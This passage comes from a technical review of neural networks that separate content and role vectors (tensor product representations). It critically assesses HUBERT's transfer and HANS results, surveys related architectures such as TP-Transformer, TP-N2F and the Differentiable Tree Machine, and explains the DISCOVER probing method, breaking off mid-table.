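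Before testing transfer, they checked that the new layer did not lower accuracy. On MNLI, HUBERT scored 84.30% and BERT 84.15%, a difference of about 15 examples. BERT with an ordinary LSTM on top scored 84.17%. These differences are too small to mean much. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the classifier's starting weights and the order of the examples, and the scores ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%.

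### Transfer from MNLI

Each transfer experiment began by fine-tuning a model on a source task. The experimenters then copied some of its learned parameters into a new model and trained that model on the target task, which changed the copied parameters further. For HUBERT, they could copy BERT's own weights, the symbol vectors, the role vectors, or any combination of these, which made seven options. Plain BERT has no symbol or role vectors, so the only option was to copy all of BERT's weights.

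The table gives accuracy on each target task's development set, with MNLI as the source. "Alone" means training on the target task without copying anything from MNLI.

| Target | BERT alone | BERT after MNLI | HUBERT alone | HUBERT after MNLI | Parts copied in HUBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI | 91.60 | 91.27 | 90.56 | 91.16 | BERT, symbols |
| QQP | 91.45 | 91.12 | 90.81 | 91.42 | Roles |
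| RTE | 71.12 | 73.65 | 61.73 | 74.01 | All three |
| SNLI | 90.45 | 90.69 | 90.66 | 91.36 | BERT, roles |
| SST | 93.23 | 92.78 | 91.28 | 92.43 | BERT, roles |

HUBERT improved on all five tasks, by 0.60 to 12.28 points, while BERT got worse on three of them. Moradshahi and colleagues conclude that BERT cannot effectively transfer its knowledge between tasks and that HUBERT's separation of symbols and roles solves the problem.

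The gains look much less impressive in the final scores. On QNLI, QQP and SST, plain BERT without transfer from MNLI was the most accurate model, and HUBERT scored below it even after transfer.

HUBERT's large gain from transfer on RTE is mostly due to its low starting score. Without transfer, it scored 61.73%, more than 9 points below BERT, probably because 2,500 examples are too few to train the new layers from scratch. Transfer raised HUBERT to 74.01%, against 73.65% for BERT after the same transfer, a difference of one example in the small development set.

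The strongest evidence for HUBERT comes from SNLI, where it started slightly ahead of BERT and finished 0.67 points ahead after transfer, a difference of about 65 examples. BERT's SNLI scores after transfer had a standard deviation of 0.4 points between runs, so the lead is larger than typical noise, though not by much. The lead might also come from HUBERT's extra layers rather than from splitting symbol and role. The transfer experiments did not include a control with equally large extra layers but no product of symbol and role.

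### How much the choice of settings could explain

Moradshahi and colleagues tried all seven copying options for HUBERT, reported the one with the highest score on the target's development set, and measured the gain on that same set. Plain BERT had only one option, for which they took the best of three runs. The best of seven tries tends to beat the best of three even if all the tries are equally good, so the comparison is biased towards HUBERT.

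A high development score can be a poor predictor of performance on new examples. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes 1,000 fine-tuning runs of BERT on MRPC, one of the GLUE tasks that the HUBERT experiments left out. The 15% of runs with the best development scores beat the average by only 0.09 points on the test set.

HUBERT's test scores are less favourable. Moradshahi and colleagues compared HUBERT after transfer from MNLI with BERT alone. HUBERT was ahead by 2.9 points on RTE, 1.15 on SNLI and 0.1 on QQP, level on QNLI, and behind by 0.9 on SST. They gave no test scores for BERT after transfer. On RTE's development set, transfer from MNLI raised BERT's score by 2.5 points, so the extra training on MNLI could explain most of HUBERT's lead on the RTE test set.

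The published table also omits the six losing options for each task, though one of the seven, copying only BERT's weights, is the control needed to test the split fairly. On three of the five tasks, the winning option includes both BERT's weights and the role vectors, and the table doesn't show how much of the gain would remain without the roles.

It is also unclear what the role vectors could carry from one task to another. The 35 vectors contain 1,120 numbers in total, in a network with more than 100 million. The role branch and the matrix W_R, which assign roles to tokens, are not among the three parts that could be copied. If they start afresh on the new task, a vector that marked nouns in MNLI might mark punctuation in QQP. Only the arrangement of the vectors would then carry over, and the penalty pushes that towards near-orthogonality on any task. The gain of 0.61 points on QQP came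 from copying the role vectors alone. That is about one and a half times the standard deviation of BERT's QQP scores, so luck and the choice among seven options could account for much of it.

### Transfer from QQP

With the paraphrase task QQP as the source, the pattern changes.

| Target | BERT alone | BERT after QQP | HUBERT alone | HUBERT after QQP | Parts copied in HUBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
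| QNLI | 91.60 | 90.96 | 88.32 | 90.55 | Symbols, roles |
| MNLI | 84.15 | 84.41 | 84.30 | 85.24 | Symbols, roles |
| RTE | 71.12 | 62.45 | 61.73 | 65.70 | Symbols |
| SNLI | 90.45 | 90.88 | 90.63 | 91.20 | Roles |
| SST | 93.23 | 92.09 | 86.12 | 91.06 | All three |

The best option included the symbol vectors on four of the five tasks, compared with two of five when MNLI was the source. BERT's weights helped less and were in the best option only for SST. In these results the symbols transferred as well as the roles did, although they should transfer less well if symbols hold the content of particular texts and roles hold general grammar.

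Transfer from QQP lowered BERT's score on RTE by 8.67 points. It raised HUBERT's score by 3.97 points to 65.70%, which is still well below the 71.12% that BERT reached without transfer.

HUBERT's scores without transfer are also lower in this table than in the MNLI one, by 2.2 points on QNLI and 5.2 points on SST. Moradshahi and colleagues used a different value for a scaling setting in the QQP experiments. With the earlier value, HUBERT alone reached 90.56% on QNLI and 91.28% on SST, matching or exceeding its scores after transfer from QQP. The reported gains of 2.23 and 4.94 points on these tasks therefore only make up for the drop caused by changing the setting.

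On MNLI itself, HUBERT after training on QQP was 1.09 points ahead of BERT alone on the development set but only 0.1 points ahead on the test set. HUBERT again kept more of its lead on SNLI, where it was 1.16 points ahead of BERT alone on the test set.

### A test of word order

The GLUE tasks seldom require a model to keep track of who did what to whom. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, designed a set of 30,000 sentence pairs called HANS to test this. A model must decide whether the first sentence of each pair implies the second. HANS targets three shortcuts that often give the right answer:

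- **Lexical overlap:** a sentence implies any sentence made from its words. This wrongly predicts that "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor".
- **Subsequence:** a sentence implies any unbroken run of its words. This wrongly predicts that "the doctor near the actor danced" implies "the actor danced".
- **Constituent:** a sentence implies every complete clause or phrase inside it. This wrongly predicts that "if the artist slept, the actor ran" implies "the artist slept".

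The shortcuts give the correct answer in half of the pairs, so a model that always follows them scores 100% on that half and 0% on the other. The lexical-overlap pairs are especially relevant to TPRs, because in many of them the two sentences have the same fillers and differ only in the roles.

Training on MNLI does little to steer a model away from the shortcuts. The training set has 2,158 examples in which lexical overlap predicts the right answer and only 261 in which it fails. In the original HANS experiment, BERT fine-tuned on MNLI got 0% of the subject-object swaps right. People recruited online averaged 76% on a sample of HANS pairs, with about the same accuracy on both halves, and three linguists averaged 97%.

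Moradshahi and colleagues tested BERT and HUBERT after training on MNLI, then again after further training on SNLI. All four models scored above 95% where the shortcuts work. The table gives their accuracy where the shortcuts fail and their overall accuracy on HANS.

| Model | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent | Mean of the three | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, MNLI only | 53.40 | 8.86 | 25.20 | 29.2 | 63.59 |
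| BERT, MNLI then SNLI | 55.22 | 2.92 | 9.40 | 22.5 | 61.03 |
| HUBERT, MNLI only | 8.40 | 2.32 | 5.52 | 5.4 | 52.31 |
| HUBERT, MNLI then SNLI | 70.02 | 3.76 | 10.92 | 28.2 | 63.22 |

After training on SNLI, HUBERT scores 5.7 points higher than BERT on examples where the shortcuts fail. Nearly all of this lead comes from the lexical overlap examples, where HUBERT's score rose from 8.40% to 70.02%. Moradshahi and colleagues interpret that rise as evidence that HUBERT encodes a word differently in different roles.

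But BERT trained on MNLI alone is the best model in the table, overall and on average where the shortcuts fail. Before the SNLI training, HUBERT was by far the worst of the four. If separate role vectors made a network sensitive to word order, HUBERT should have had an advantage from the start. Moradshahi and colleagues suggest its extra parameters made it fit MNLI's shortcuts more closely. That may be right, but it also means the role vectors did not prevent HUBERT from ignoring roles.

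HANS scores also depend heavily on chance. In the 100 BERT runs by McCoy and colleagues, accuracy on lexical-overlap pairs where the shortcut fails ranged from 5% to 55%, with a mean of 28% and a standard deviation of 12 points. On subject-object swaps alone, it ranged from 0% to 66%. Moradshahi and colleagues saw similar swings, ran each model with at least three random seeds, and reported the best scores. Their 53.40% for BERT is near the top of the 5% to 55% range, and their 8.40% for HUBERT is near the bottom. Two ordinary BERT runs often differ by about 15 points, which is HUBERT's lead over BERT after SNLI.

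HUBERT's score of 70.02% is still higher than any of the 100 runs. One possible explanation is that fine-tuned models fall into two kinds. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes the 100 BERT models as a mix of models that use syntax and models that treat a sentence almost as a bag of words. Later work found that the two groups sit in separate regions of the space of possible weights. HUBERT's jump from 8% to 70% could mean that its new run ended up in the better region, for reasons that may have little to do with roles.

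BERT kept all the weights it had learned from MNLI when it was then trained on SNLI, whereas HUBERT kept only its symbol and role vectors, a total of 2,720 numbers. After SNLI, HUBERT is therefore mostly a model trained on that task, while BERT is a model trained on both. The paper does not give scores for BERT and HUBERT trained on SNLI alone, which would be needed to tell whether the vectors from MNLI contributed anything.

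There is some evidence that built-in structure can help with HANS. In the original experiments, SPINN, a model that receives a parse tree of each sentence, did better on the subsequence and constituent pairs than two models without parse trees, though all three learned from MNLI. But ordinary BERT, without a role layer, did very well on HANS once McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 training examples of the same types as those in HANS. When they left some types out of the added training data, BERT handled some of the missing types and failed on others, so it had partly learned patterns specific to the training examples.

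### Roles and parts of speech

Moradshahi and colleagues also examined whether the roles had come to reflect grammar. For each token in MNLI, they treated the two roles with the highest weights as a single label. They then counted how often each label occurred with each part of speech.

Some labels matched a part of speech well. One was assigned almost exclusively to nouns, and another to punctuation marks. Others were less specific. One was common for nouns, verbs and adjectives, and another occurred with nearly everything. The paper also notes that MNLI has 36 part-of-speech tags, close to HUBERT's 35 roles, but the number of roles was a design choice rather than something the network learned.

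These counts show that the role weights contain grammatical information. They are weak evidence for a clean split between symbol and role, because there is no matching count for the symbols. Both branches take BERT's vectors as input, and those vectors already contain a good deal of grammar, so the symbols might track parts of speech just as well. A word's part of speech is also often predictable from the word itself, so a network could group punctuation marks together without representing anything about sentence structure.

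Part of speech isn't the kind of role needed to solve the binding problem either, since "cats" is a noun in both "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats".

In *Enriching Transformers with Structured Tensor-Product Representations for Abstractive Summarization*, Jiang, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2021) tested a similar split in a later transformer, whose layers bind fillers to roles from a learned list. They trained probes to predict the part of speech of the next word in a summary. At the last layer, the probes scored 56.0 out of 100 on the roles and 73.9 on the fillers. On a task that depends more on meaning, telling names of people from names of places and other things, the scores were 42.2 and 76.1. The roles lean towards grammar, but the fillers contain more of it than the roles do. This model computes each role from its filler, so the fillers must contain any grammatical information the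 roles have. HUBERT computes its symbols and roles separately from the same BERT vectors, and nothing in its training removes grammar from the symbols.

### After HUBERT

Nobody seems to have independently replicated HUBERT's transfer results or repeated the experiment with the missing controls. The evidence for the paper's central claim is still a small, fairly consistent advantage on SNLI and a striking HANS score that may be due in large part to chance.

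Interest in the question faded partly because the tests changed. By 2020, several transformers had passed the human baselines on GLUE, as McCoy and colleagues noted. Researchers also stopped making a separate copy of a model for every task. They now usually give one large model an instruction or a few examples in its prompt and use the same weights for all tasks, so there is no second copy to receive role vectors from the first.

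Work on TPRs followed this change. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) examines how a transformer could learn a pattern from its prompt by manipulating symbol structures, represented as TPRs. Zhang and McCoy analysed ModernBERT, a newer BERT-type model, by fitting TPRs to its finished encodings instead of adding a layer. TPRs are also still used in models for particular tasks. *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) describes one that answers questions about where objects are by storing pairs of entities and relations in a TPR-like memory. To separate content from role throughout a network, designers such as Jiang and colleagues built the split into every layer and trained the model from scratch.

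## Other language models built with separate content and role vectors

Between 2017 and 2024, researchers built several other networks that use separate vectors for content and role. They differ in where the role vectors come from, how these combine with the content vectors, and how the rest of the network uses the result.

| Network | Where the role comes from | Binding | What reads the result | Main test |
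|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor Product Recurrent Network (2017) | Learned list | Tensor product | Ordinary layers | Questions about Wikipedia passages |
| TP-Transformer (2019) | Computed freely for each token | Elementwise product | Ordinary layers | Mathematics problems |
| TP-N2F (2020) | Learned list | Tensor product | Ordinary layers, then unbinding | Turning problems into programs |
| TP-Transformer for summaries (2021) | Learned list | Elementwise product | Ordinary layers | Summarizing articles |
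| Differentiable Tree Machine (2023) | Fixed in advance, one per tree position | Tensor product | Fixed tree operations | Rearranging parse trees |

### Answering questions with a recurrent network

HUBERT's selectors come from the Tensor Product Recurrent Network, which Palangi, Smolensky and colleagues (2017) described in *Question-Answering with Grammatically-Interpretable Representations*. They took BiDAF, a strong question-answering system at the time, and replaced the LSTM units in one of its six layers with units that produce bindings.

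As in HUBERT, the unit binds a weighted mix of symbol vectors to a weighted mix of role vectors for each word. Both sets of weights depend on the word itself and on the binding for the previous word, so a word can get different roles in different contexts. Instead of using a softmax, the unit computes each weight as a separate number between 0 and 1, and training adds a penalty to each set of weights a:

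Σ aᵢ²(1 − aᵢ)² + (Σ aᵢ² − 1)²

The first part is zero only if every weight is 0 or 1, and the second only if the squared weights add up to 1, so both are zero only when the unit selects exactly one item from the list. BiDAF's later layers use the binding as an ordinary vector, so the network never unbinds anything.

Palangi and colleagues tested their new network on SQuAD, a collection of more than 100,000 questions whose answers are passages of Wikipedia text. The network found the exact answer to 63.8% of the development questions, compared with 62.8% for BiDAF. On the test set, it scored 66.6% and BiDAF scored 67.1%. Separating symbols from roles made almost no difference to accuracy, which was good enough for the researchers because they mainly wanted a network they could interpret.

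The model used for interpretation was a smaller version, with 100 symbols and 20 roles instead of 600 and 100. It was trained without grammatical labels, but six of its 20 roles matched recognizable categories. Words that strongly activated one of these roles were determiners, such as "the" or "its", 96% of the time. Of the words assigned to another role, 82% were verbs or adjectives, but only 4% of verbs were assigned to it, so a role can be quite specific to a category and still miss most of its words.

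One role separated subject pronouns from object pronouns. It had a high weight for 111 of 124 uses of "he" and all 77 uses of "they", but for only one of 27 uses of "him" and none of 34 uses of "them". English uses different words for these subject and object pronouns, so the network could have learned the difference word by word. The analysis doesn't show that a noun like "cats" gets a different role as subject than as object, which is the distinction that matters for "cats chase dogs".

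Questions about the television series *Doctor Who* give better evidence that context influences roles. The phrase is usually a name, but in "the first Doctor Who" it acts as a common noun. One role marked this difference with 7 errors in 185 cases, while a standard part-of-speech tagger made 46. The words are the same in both uses, so the role must depend on context. However, this is only one phrase, and having 20 roles to search makes it easier to find a good match by chance.

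The symbols partly reflected meaning. One grouped occupations, and another covered every use of "June" but none of "September". They also reflected grammar, since "who" tended to get different symbols when it was a question word and when it was part of a name.

### Producing output by unbinding

A few networks of the same period do use unbinding. In *Tensor Product Generation Networks for Deep NLP Modeling*, Huang, Smolensky and colleagues (2017) present one that captions images. They interpret it as generating a sequence of grammatical categories and using each one to retrieve a word from an encoded plan. It outperformed LSTM baselines on COCO, a standard captioning dataset.

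*Mapping Natural-language Problems to Formal-language Solutions Using Structured Neural Representations* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2020) introduced TP-N2F, which turns a problem stated in words into a short program. For example, if subtracting 20 from 60% of a number leaves 88, the target program to find the number adds 20 and 88, divides 60 by 100, and divides the first result by the second to get 180.

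TP-N2F selects a filler and a role for each word from learned lists, much as the question-answering network does, and adds up the bindings. An ordinary network transforms the sum, and a decoder then produces one tensor with three indices for each step of the program. The decoder treats this tensor as if it had the form

H = a₁ ⊗ r ⊗ p₁ + a₂ ⊗ r ⊗ p₂

where r is the vector for an operation such as "divide", a₁ and a₂ are its arguments, and p₁ and p₂ are the first and second argument positions. Multiplying H by the unbinding vector for p₁ leaves a₁ ⊗ r, and unbinding r from that gives a₁. The earlier scheme for facts such as "John is at the office at time 2" requires knowing all the other arguments to recover one, but in TP-N2F it is enough to know the operation and the position.

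Unusually, H gets its TPR structure from the way the decoder unbinds it, and no part of the network constructs it as a TPR. Training only favors tensors that give the right program when unbound, and Chen and colleagues prove that any such tensor must equal the TPR for that program, apart from a component that has no effect on unbinding. TP-N2F did considerably better than LSTM-based models on two benchmarks. After tests that removed the TPRs, Chen and colleagues attribute this improvement to having them in both the encoder and the decoder.

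### Role vectors inside attention

*Enhancing the Transformer With Explicit Relational Encoding for Math Problem Solving* (Schlag, Smolensky and colleagues, 2019) proposed the TP-Transformer. In an ordinary transformer, each attention head gives a token a weighted average of vectors from other tokens. The TP-Transformer also computes a role vector for each head from the token's current encoding. It multiplies the average by this role vector, entry by entry, and then combines the results from all the heads. The role vector is supposed to describe how the token relates to the content it retrieved, for example that a number is the second argument of a division sign.

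The expressions (a/b)/(c/d) and (a/d)/(c/b) motivate the design. Suppose a retrieves information from b, c retrieves it from d, and a later token averages the results. In a network consisting only of attention, the average would be the same if a had retrieved from d and c from b. Multiplying the retrieved information by one role vector at a and a different one at c removes the ambiguity. A full transformer has several heads and nonlinear layers, which could also distinguish the two expressions, so the argument doesn't show that role vectors are necessary.

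Schlag and colleagues tested the design on the Mathematics Dataset, which has 56 types of problem, from arithmetic to probability. The test set includes interpolation problems, which resemble the training problems, and extrapolation problems, which go beyond them. An answer counts only if every character is correct.

| Model | Parameters | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer | 44.2 million | 79.54% | 53.28% |
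| TP-Transformer | 49.1 million | 81.92% | 54.67% |
| TP-Transformer B | 43.0 million | 80.52% | 52.04% |
| TP-Transformer C | 30.0 million | 79.02% | 54.71% |

The full TP-Transformer has 11% more parameters than the plain transformer. Version B, which is slightly smaller than the plain transformer, scores only 1.0 point higher than it on interpolation and 1.2 points lower on extrapolation. Version C has about a third fewer parameters than the plain transformer, but it scores nearly as well on interpolation and has the best extrapolation score of the four models. The reason for this order is unclear, and with one score per model, some of the differences may be noise.

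The gain might come from gating rather than from roles. A gate, a common network component, also multiplies a vector by another that depends on the token's current state, strengthening some entries and weakening others. Schlag and colleagues point out the similarity, but they do not compare their model with a gated transformer.

The learned role vectors seem to reflect structure. Schlag and colleagues sorted the role vectors of one randomly chosen head into 20 clusters, using 128 arithmetic problems. Digits in numerators and denominators fell into separate clusters. When a problem divided by a fraction, that fraction's denominator was in a numerator cluster, which makes sense because dividing by 3/7 is the same as multiplying by 7/3. Position in a fraction is closer to a true structural role than part of speech is, since the same digit can be in either position. The analysis covers only one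 head in the final encoder layer, and the researchers identified the numerator and denominator roles by hand.

### Summaries with a list of roles

Jiang and colleagues adapted the TP-Transformer to summarization by giving every layer a list of 50 role vectors. Each of eight heads averages these vectors using softmax weights, and the network joins the eight averages into one role vector. It then multiplies the role vector entry by entry with the filler and adds the filler to the product, so the content also passes through unbound.

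The largest weight was above 0.98 in more than 90% of cases, even though no penalty pushed the heads towards all-or-nothing choices. Eight choices from a list of 50 still allow 50⁸, or about 39 trillion, combinations, so the roles could encode much more than grammar.

The table gives the ROUGE-1 score, which measures how many words a summary shares with a human-written one. All three models were trained from scratch on each dataset.

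| Source of the articles | Plain transformer | Roles from a list | Freely computed roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC, one-sentence summaries | 34.46 | 35.84 | 32.01 |
| WikiHow instructions | 35.91 | 36.70 | 30.13 |
| Scientific papers | 38.01 | 38.36 | 34.68 |
| CNN and Daily Mail | 41.22 | 41.01 | 40.68 |

Choosing roles from a list improved results modestly on three datasets and not at all on the fourth. The gain was largest for the BBC articles, whose summaries combine facts from several parts of the text and copy little of its wording. The model with a list has 6% more parameters than the plain transformer, and Jiang and colleagues didn't test a plain transformer of the same size. The extra parameters alone probably don't explain the gain, because the model with freely computed roles was the largest of the three and did worst on every dataset. The same design had done best on mathematics,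 but that success didn't carry over to language.

Jiang and colleagues also asked people to compare 120 pairs of summaries from each of two datasets. For grammar on the BBC articles, the new model won 47 comparisons and the plain transformer won 39. For overall quality on WikiHow, the new model won 59 and the transformer 43. The paper calls both differences significant, but if the two models were equally good, splits at least this uneven would occur about 45% and 14% of the time, respectively.

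Their probes also covered two tasks close to the binding problem. The first was to label the grammatical relation between two words, such as subject or object. In the last layer, the probe scored 60.8 out of 100 on the role vectors and 86.8 on the filler vectors. The second was to tell who performs an action from who undergoes it, and the probe scored 71.8 on the roles and 79.2 on the fillers. Most of the information about who did what to whom was therefore available in the filler vectors, which were meant for content.

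### Computing on trees

*Differentiable Tree Operations Promote Compositional Generalization* (Soulos, Hu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Differentiable Tree Machine. Each position in a binary tree has its own fixed role vector, orthogonal to all the others, so the machine doesn't have to learn its roles. It changes trees only with Smolensky's linear operations for extracting a branch and joining two trees, though in this model joining also places the two trees under a new word.

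The machine learns the order in which to use its operations. At each step, a transformer layer takes compressed versions of all the trees in memory and assigns weights to the operations and to the trees they apply to. The machine then stores the weighted sum of the results as a new tree. By the end of training, nearly all the weight is on one choice at each step, so the researchers can read the steps as a program. The weighted sums are essential early in training. Versions that had to make all-or-nothing choices throughout training had an accuracy below 10%.

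One program showed how the machine inserts a new word. The extraction operations can't do this, and joining seems to require existing trees. The program took the missing right branch of a tree with only one child, which produced an empty tree, and then joined empty trees under the new word.

The main task was converting between parse trees of active sentences and trees of their logical form, with 10,000 training examples. One test set contained adjectives not seen in training, and another contained longer strings of adjectives in new tree positions. The tree machine got 100% on both. A plain transformer and an LSTM got 0% on both, and two networks designed for trees got 0% on the new adjectives and at most 10% on the new structures. On a different task, extracting part of a tree according to a code, the tree machine got 94% and 93% on the same two kinds of test, while the others got 47% to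 74%. On familiar examples, it got 95% and the others got 100%.

Soulos and colleagues then let the machine learn its tree operations instead of fixing them. Accuracy on new adjectives stayed at 99%, but accuracy on new structures fell to 35%. The first result follows from separating fillers from roles, because an operation that acts only on roles moves every word the same way, even one it has never moved before. Handling new structures depended largely on the fixed operations that the researchers had supplied.

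The memory needed for the fixed roles grows quickly with the depth of the tree. *Compositional Generalization Across Distributional Shifts with Sparse Tree Operations* (Soulos, Conklin and colleagues, 2024) reduces it by storing only the occupied positions, each with a binary address. The path "left, then right" has the address 110. Reading from the right, 0 means left, the next 1 means right, and the last 1 marks the end of the path. To extract the left branch, the machine keeps the addresses that end in 0 and deletes that digit, so 110 becomes 11, the address of a right child. This scheme is equivalent to a TPR whose role vectors each have a single non-zero entry.

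The new version has about 1 million parameters instead of 72 million, mainly because attention replaced the large matrix that compressed each tree. It ran about 13 times faster and used 9.7 gigabytes of memory instead of 12.3. Keeping only the 1,024 tree nodes with the largest vectors reduced memory use to 1.8 gigabytes but lowered accuracy on new structures from 100% to 95%.

The sparse machine can also take a sentence as input, treating each word as a tree with one node, so it could be tested on a wider range of tasks. The scores below are the best of five runs.

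| Test | Plain transformer | Sparse tree machine |
|---|---|---|
| Translating programs with a new variable name | 3% | 61% |
| SCAN: a word absent from training | 0% | 99% |
| SCAN: longer sequences | 7% | 75% |
| SCAN: familiar words in very different combinations | 2% | 3% |
| GeoQuery: familiar kinds of question | 88% | 73% |
| GeoQuery: new question templates | 79% | 20% |

SCAN is an artificial task of turning commands into sequences of actions, and GeoQuery is a task of turning English questions into database queries. The machine handles new words well, but it did no better than a transformer at recombining familiar words, which is a more direct test of the benefit TPRs are meant to provide. Its score on longer sequences depended on a parser that supplied the tree structure of the outputs, and fell to 6% with a generic tree shape instead. Soulos and colleagues are cautious about the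 GeoQuery results because the dataset has only about 500 training examples, but it was the only one of these tasks with questions in natural English.

### Learning to find the roles

A network that isn't given a tree has to work out from the input which vector should be the role and which the filler. It can get this wrong on a new combination even though binding and unbinding are exact. *Attention-based Iterative Decomposition for Tensor Product Representation* (Park, Choi and Lee, 2024) describes a method that estimates each role and filler, then refines the estimates over several rounds of attention. In each round, the method divides the attention weight of each part of the input among the roles and fillers. *Discrete Dictionary-based Decomposition Layer for Structured Representation Learning* (Park, Kim and Lee, 2024) introduces D3, which instead finds the few entries closest to the input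 in learned dictionaries and mixes them to produce a role or filler.

Networks were trained to remember pairs of symbols, then tested on new combinations. In the hardest version, one group of first symbols appeared in training only with one group of second symbols, and the test paired it with another group. D3 reached nearly 100% accuracy. Neither an existing TPR memory network nor the same network with the attention method could generalize to the new pairs. All three used the same mathematics for binding, so the difference must come from how well each network found the roles and fillers.

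Results were less clear-cut on a set of short stories with questions, where the test used names that had not appeared in that type of story. For one memory network, D3 reduced the error rate from 8.7% to 3.5%, and the attention method reduced it to 5.6%. For another, the attention method reduced it from 2.9% to 1.2%, and D3 reduced it to 2.0%.

Both papers also include a test on ordinary text, using WikiText-103, a large collection of Wikipedia articles. The measure is perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better. A transformer with a simplified form of attention and 44.0 million parameters scored 37.53. The attention method lowered this by 1.0% to 37.15, and the best version of D3 lowered it by 1.4% to 37.01, both with less than 1% more parameters. One version of D3 made the model slightly worse. The D3 results come from a single run.

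### Scale and unsupervised roles

In the comparisons closest to equal model size, the gains are about 1% on WikiText-103 and one percentage point on the Mathematics Dataset, and the second gain doesn't extend to harder problems. The large gains are on artificial tasks with new symbols or structures. Model size can't explain the large gains, since the tree machine kept them after losing nearly all its parameters.

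The question-answering network and the TP-Transformer both learned roles that match grammatical or arithmetic categories, without labels for those categories. But the researchers matched roles to categories by inspection, and only for some of the roles. They didn't change a role vector to see whether the output changed as their interpretation predicts, so the matches are better evidence of what the vectors contain than of how the networks work.

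All of these tests were on a far smaller scale than current language models, which have billions of parameters and learn from huge amounts of general text. The largest model here with a published size is the original tree machine, with 72 million parameters. Soulos and colleagues deliberately left out models with substantial pretraining to compare the architectures alone. Their results therefore don't show how much the built-in structure would add to a model that has already learned from large amounts of text.

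## Testing whether ordinary networks form such encodings

Researchers have to examine an ordinary network's finished encodings to find out whether it has learned fillers and roles. McCoy and colleagues trace the first such search to Monner and Reggia, whose 2012 analysis of a simplified LSTM depended on the details of that one network. In 2018, McCoy and colleagues introduced a method, now called DISCOVER, that works on many kinds of network. Researchers use it to try to replace the whole process that produces the encodings with a formula for a linearly transformed TPR.

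### How DISCOVER works

The simplest networks to test have two parts. An encoder turns the input into one vector, and a decoder produces the output from that vector alone. Suppose such a network has learned to reverse lists of letters, so that it answers Q M Z C with C Z M Q. To find out how the vector between the two parts records the order of the letters, an analyst follows four steps:

1. Freeze the trained network and collect its encodings of many lists.
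2. Choose a role scheme, a rule that assigns a role to every letter in a list.
3. Fit the formula for a linearly transformed TPR to the encodings, by adjusting the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b until the squared difference between the formula's vectors and the network's is as small as possible.
4. Feed the formula's vectors for new lists to the network's own decoder, without further training, and count how often the entire output is correct.

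The count in step 4 is the substitution accuracy. In the 2026 experiments, McCoy and colleagues fitted the formula on 50,000 lists of one to six letters and tested it on 5,000 others. The filler and role vectors had 20 entries each, and W turned their 400 products into the 64 numbers of the network's encoding.

Squared error alone would be a poor test, because it weights every direction in the encoding equally. The decoder's output may depend heavily on some directions and not at all on others, so a formula with a small average error could still lose the component that distinguishes Q M from M Q. Substitution accuracy avoids this problem, but it measures correct answers rather than agreement with the network, so a formula can score higher than the network it approximates.

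### Choosing the roles

The letters are the obvious fillers, but there are many reasonable ways to define their roles. The table shows five role schemes for the list Q M Z C, where # marks the edge of the list.

| Role scheme | Q | M | Z | C | Roles needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | first | second | third | fourth | 6 |
| Right-to-left | fourth from last | third from last | second from last | last | 6 |
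| Bidirectional | (0, 3) | (1, 2) | (2, 1) | (3, 0) | 21 |
| Wickelroles | #_M | Q_Z | M_C | Z_# | 729 |
| Bag of words | present | present | present | present | 1 |

A bidirectional role gives the number of letters to the left and right of a letter. The role (1, 2) can occur only in a list of four letters, so each list length has its own set of roles, and lengths of one to six give 1 + 2 + … + 6 = 21 roles in total. Wickelroles, named after the psychologist Wayne Wickelgren, define a letter's role by its two neighbours. Each neighbour can be any of 26 letters or the edge of the list, which gives 27 × 27 = 729 roles. The bag of words gives every letter the same role.

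McCoy and colleagues trained ten copies of a recurrent network to reverse lists and fitted all five schemes to each copy. With bidirectional roles, substitution accuracy was at least 99.98% for every copy. Right-to-left roles did nearly as well, while left-to-right roles and the bag of words did badly.

The two one-directional schemes can be told apart only if the lists vary in length. If every list had four letters, the third letter from the left would always be the second from last, and the schemes would differ only in how they label the roles. With varied lengths, Z is third from the left in both Q M Z and Q M Z C, so a left-to-right formula must use the same vector for it in both lists. But the decoder has to output Z first for Q M Z and second for Q M Z C, so encoding it differently in the two lists could help the network.

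The formula is restrictive enough that a good fit is informative. With left-to-right roles, the encoding of Q M Z minus that of Q S plus that of V S must equal the encoding of V M Z, because the terms for Q and S cancel. A network with many nonlinear steps need not satisfy such equations. Bidirectional roles are less restrictive, since they impose these equations only among lists of the same length.

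### Four kinds of network

Because a recurrent network that reverses lists could be a special case, in 2026 McCoy and colleagues trained four kinds of network to copy a list, reverse it, or interleave it by taking letters alternately from the two ends, so that Q M Z V R becomes Q R M V Z. They trained ten networks of each kind on each task and fitted five role schemes to each of the 120 networks. All the networks performed their tasks almost perfectly.

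Bidirectional roles fitted well for all twelve combinations, with an average substitution accuracy of 97.3% for one and above 99% for the other eleven. The bag of words failed for all twelve. Wickelroles always did worse than bidirectional roles, even though they have about 35 times as many role vectors to adjust.

The four kinds of network don't provide equally strong evidence:

- **Multilayer perceptron:** This network receives the vectors for all the letters side by side, applies linear maps, and sets negative numbers to zero. Before that last step, its encoding is a linearly transformed TPR whatever the network has learned, so the good fit is not very surprising.
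- **Standard transformer:** This network produces one vector per letter, and its decoder can use all of them. McCoy and colleagues assumed that each vector held a single letter and its role, so this test did not involve a sum of bindings.
- **Recurrent network:** This network reads the letters one at a time and must store the whole list in its final vector. Nothing in its design gives that vector the form of a TPR.
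- **Bottleneck transformer:** McCoy and colleagues designed this variant for the study. Its decoder can use only the vector at the first position, which must therefore hold the whole list.

The recurrent network and the bottleneck transformer are the best evidence that training can produce a sum of bindings. The bottleneck transformer that reverses lists had the lowest score, 97.3%.

The task influences which roles fit. McCoy and colleagues showed this in 2018 for recurrent networks that process lists of up to six digits. The table gives substitution accuracy, averaged over five networks per task.

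| Task | Left-to-right | Right-to-left | Bidirectional | Wickelroles | Bag of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
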